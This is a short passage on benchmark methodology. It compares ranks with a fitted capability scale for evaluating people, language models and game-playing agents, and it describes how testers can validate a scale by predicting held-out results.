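Ranks are usually safer than a fitted scale for comparing people, language models and game-playing agents together. They require only that each benchmark put the entrants in the right order, so they remain correct even if a person finds a test easy and a model finds it hard. A scale that gives each test a single difficulty would misjudge at least one of them. Ranks are also safer when few entrants have taken the same tests, because a fitted scale then depends heavily on assumptions such as the lab's ordering of experts and generalists.

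The extra assumptions are easier to justify when we compare only language models, because they share many benchmarks and a single capability already predicts much of how they score. We also need a scale, rather than ranks, to measure how fast models are improving, or to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

Testers can check a scale before relying on it by hiding some of the results, fitting the scale to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. Luo and colleagues did this with 100 models and found that adding the map improved the predictions in all ten trials. When the entrants are of different kinds, testers should check the errors separately for each kind. If the scale consistently underestimates how well people do on puzzles, testers should fit people and models separately or go back to ranks.

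Someone deciding whether to hand a job to a machine also needs more than a ranking, because the best available model would rank first whether it succeeded on 60% of such jobs or 99%.
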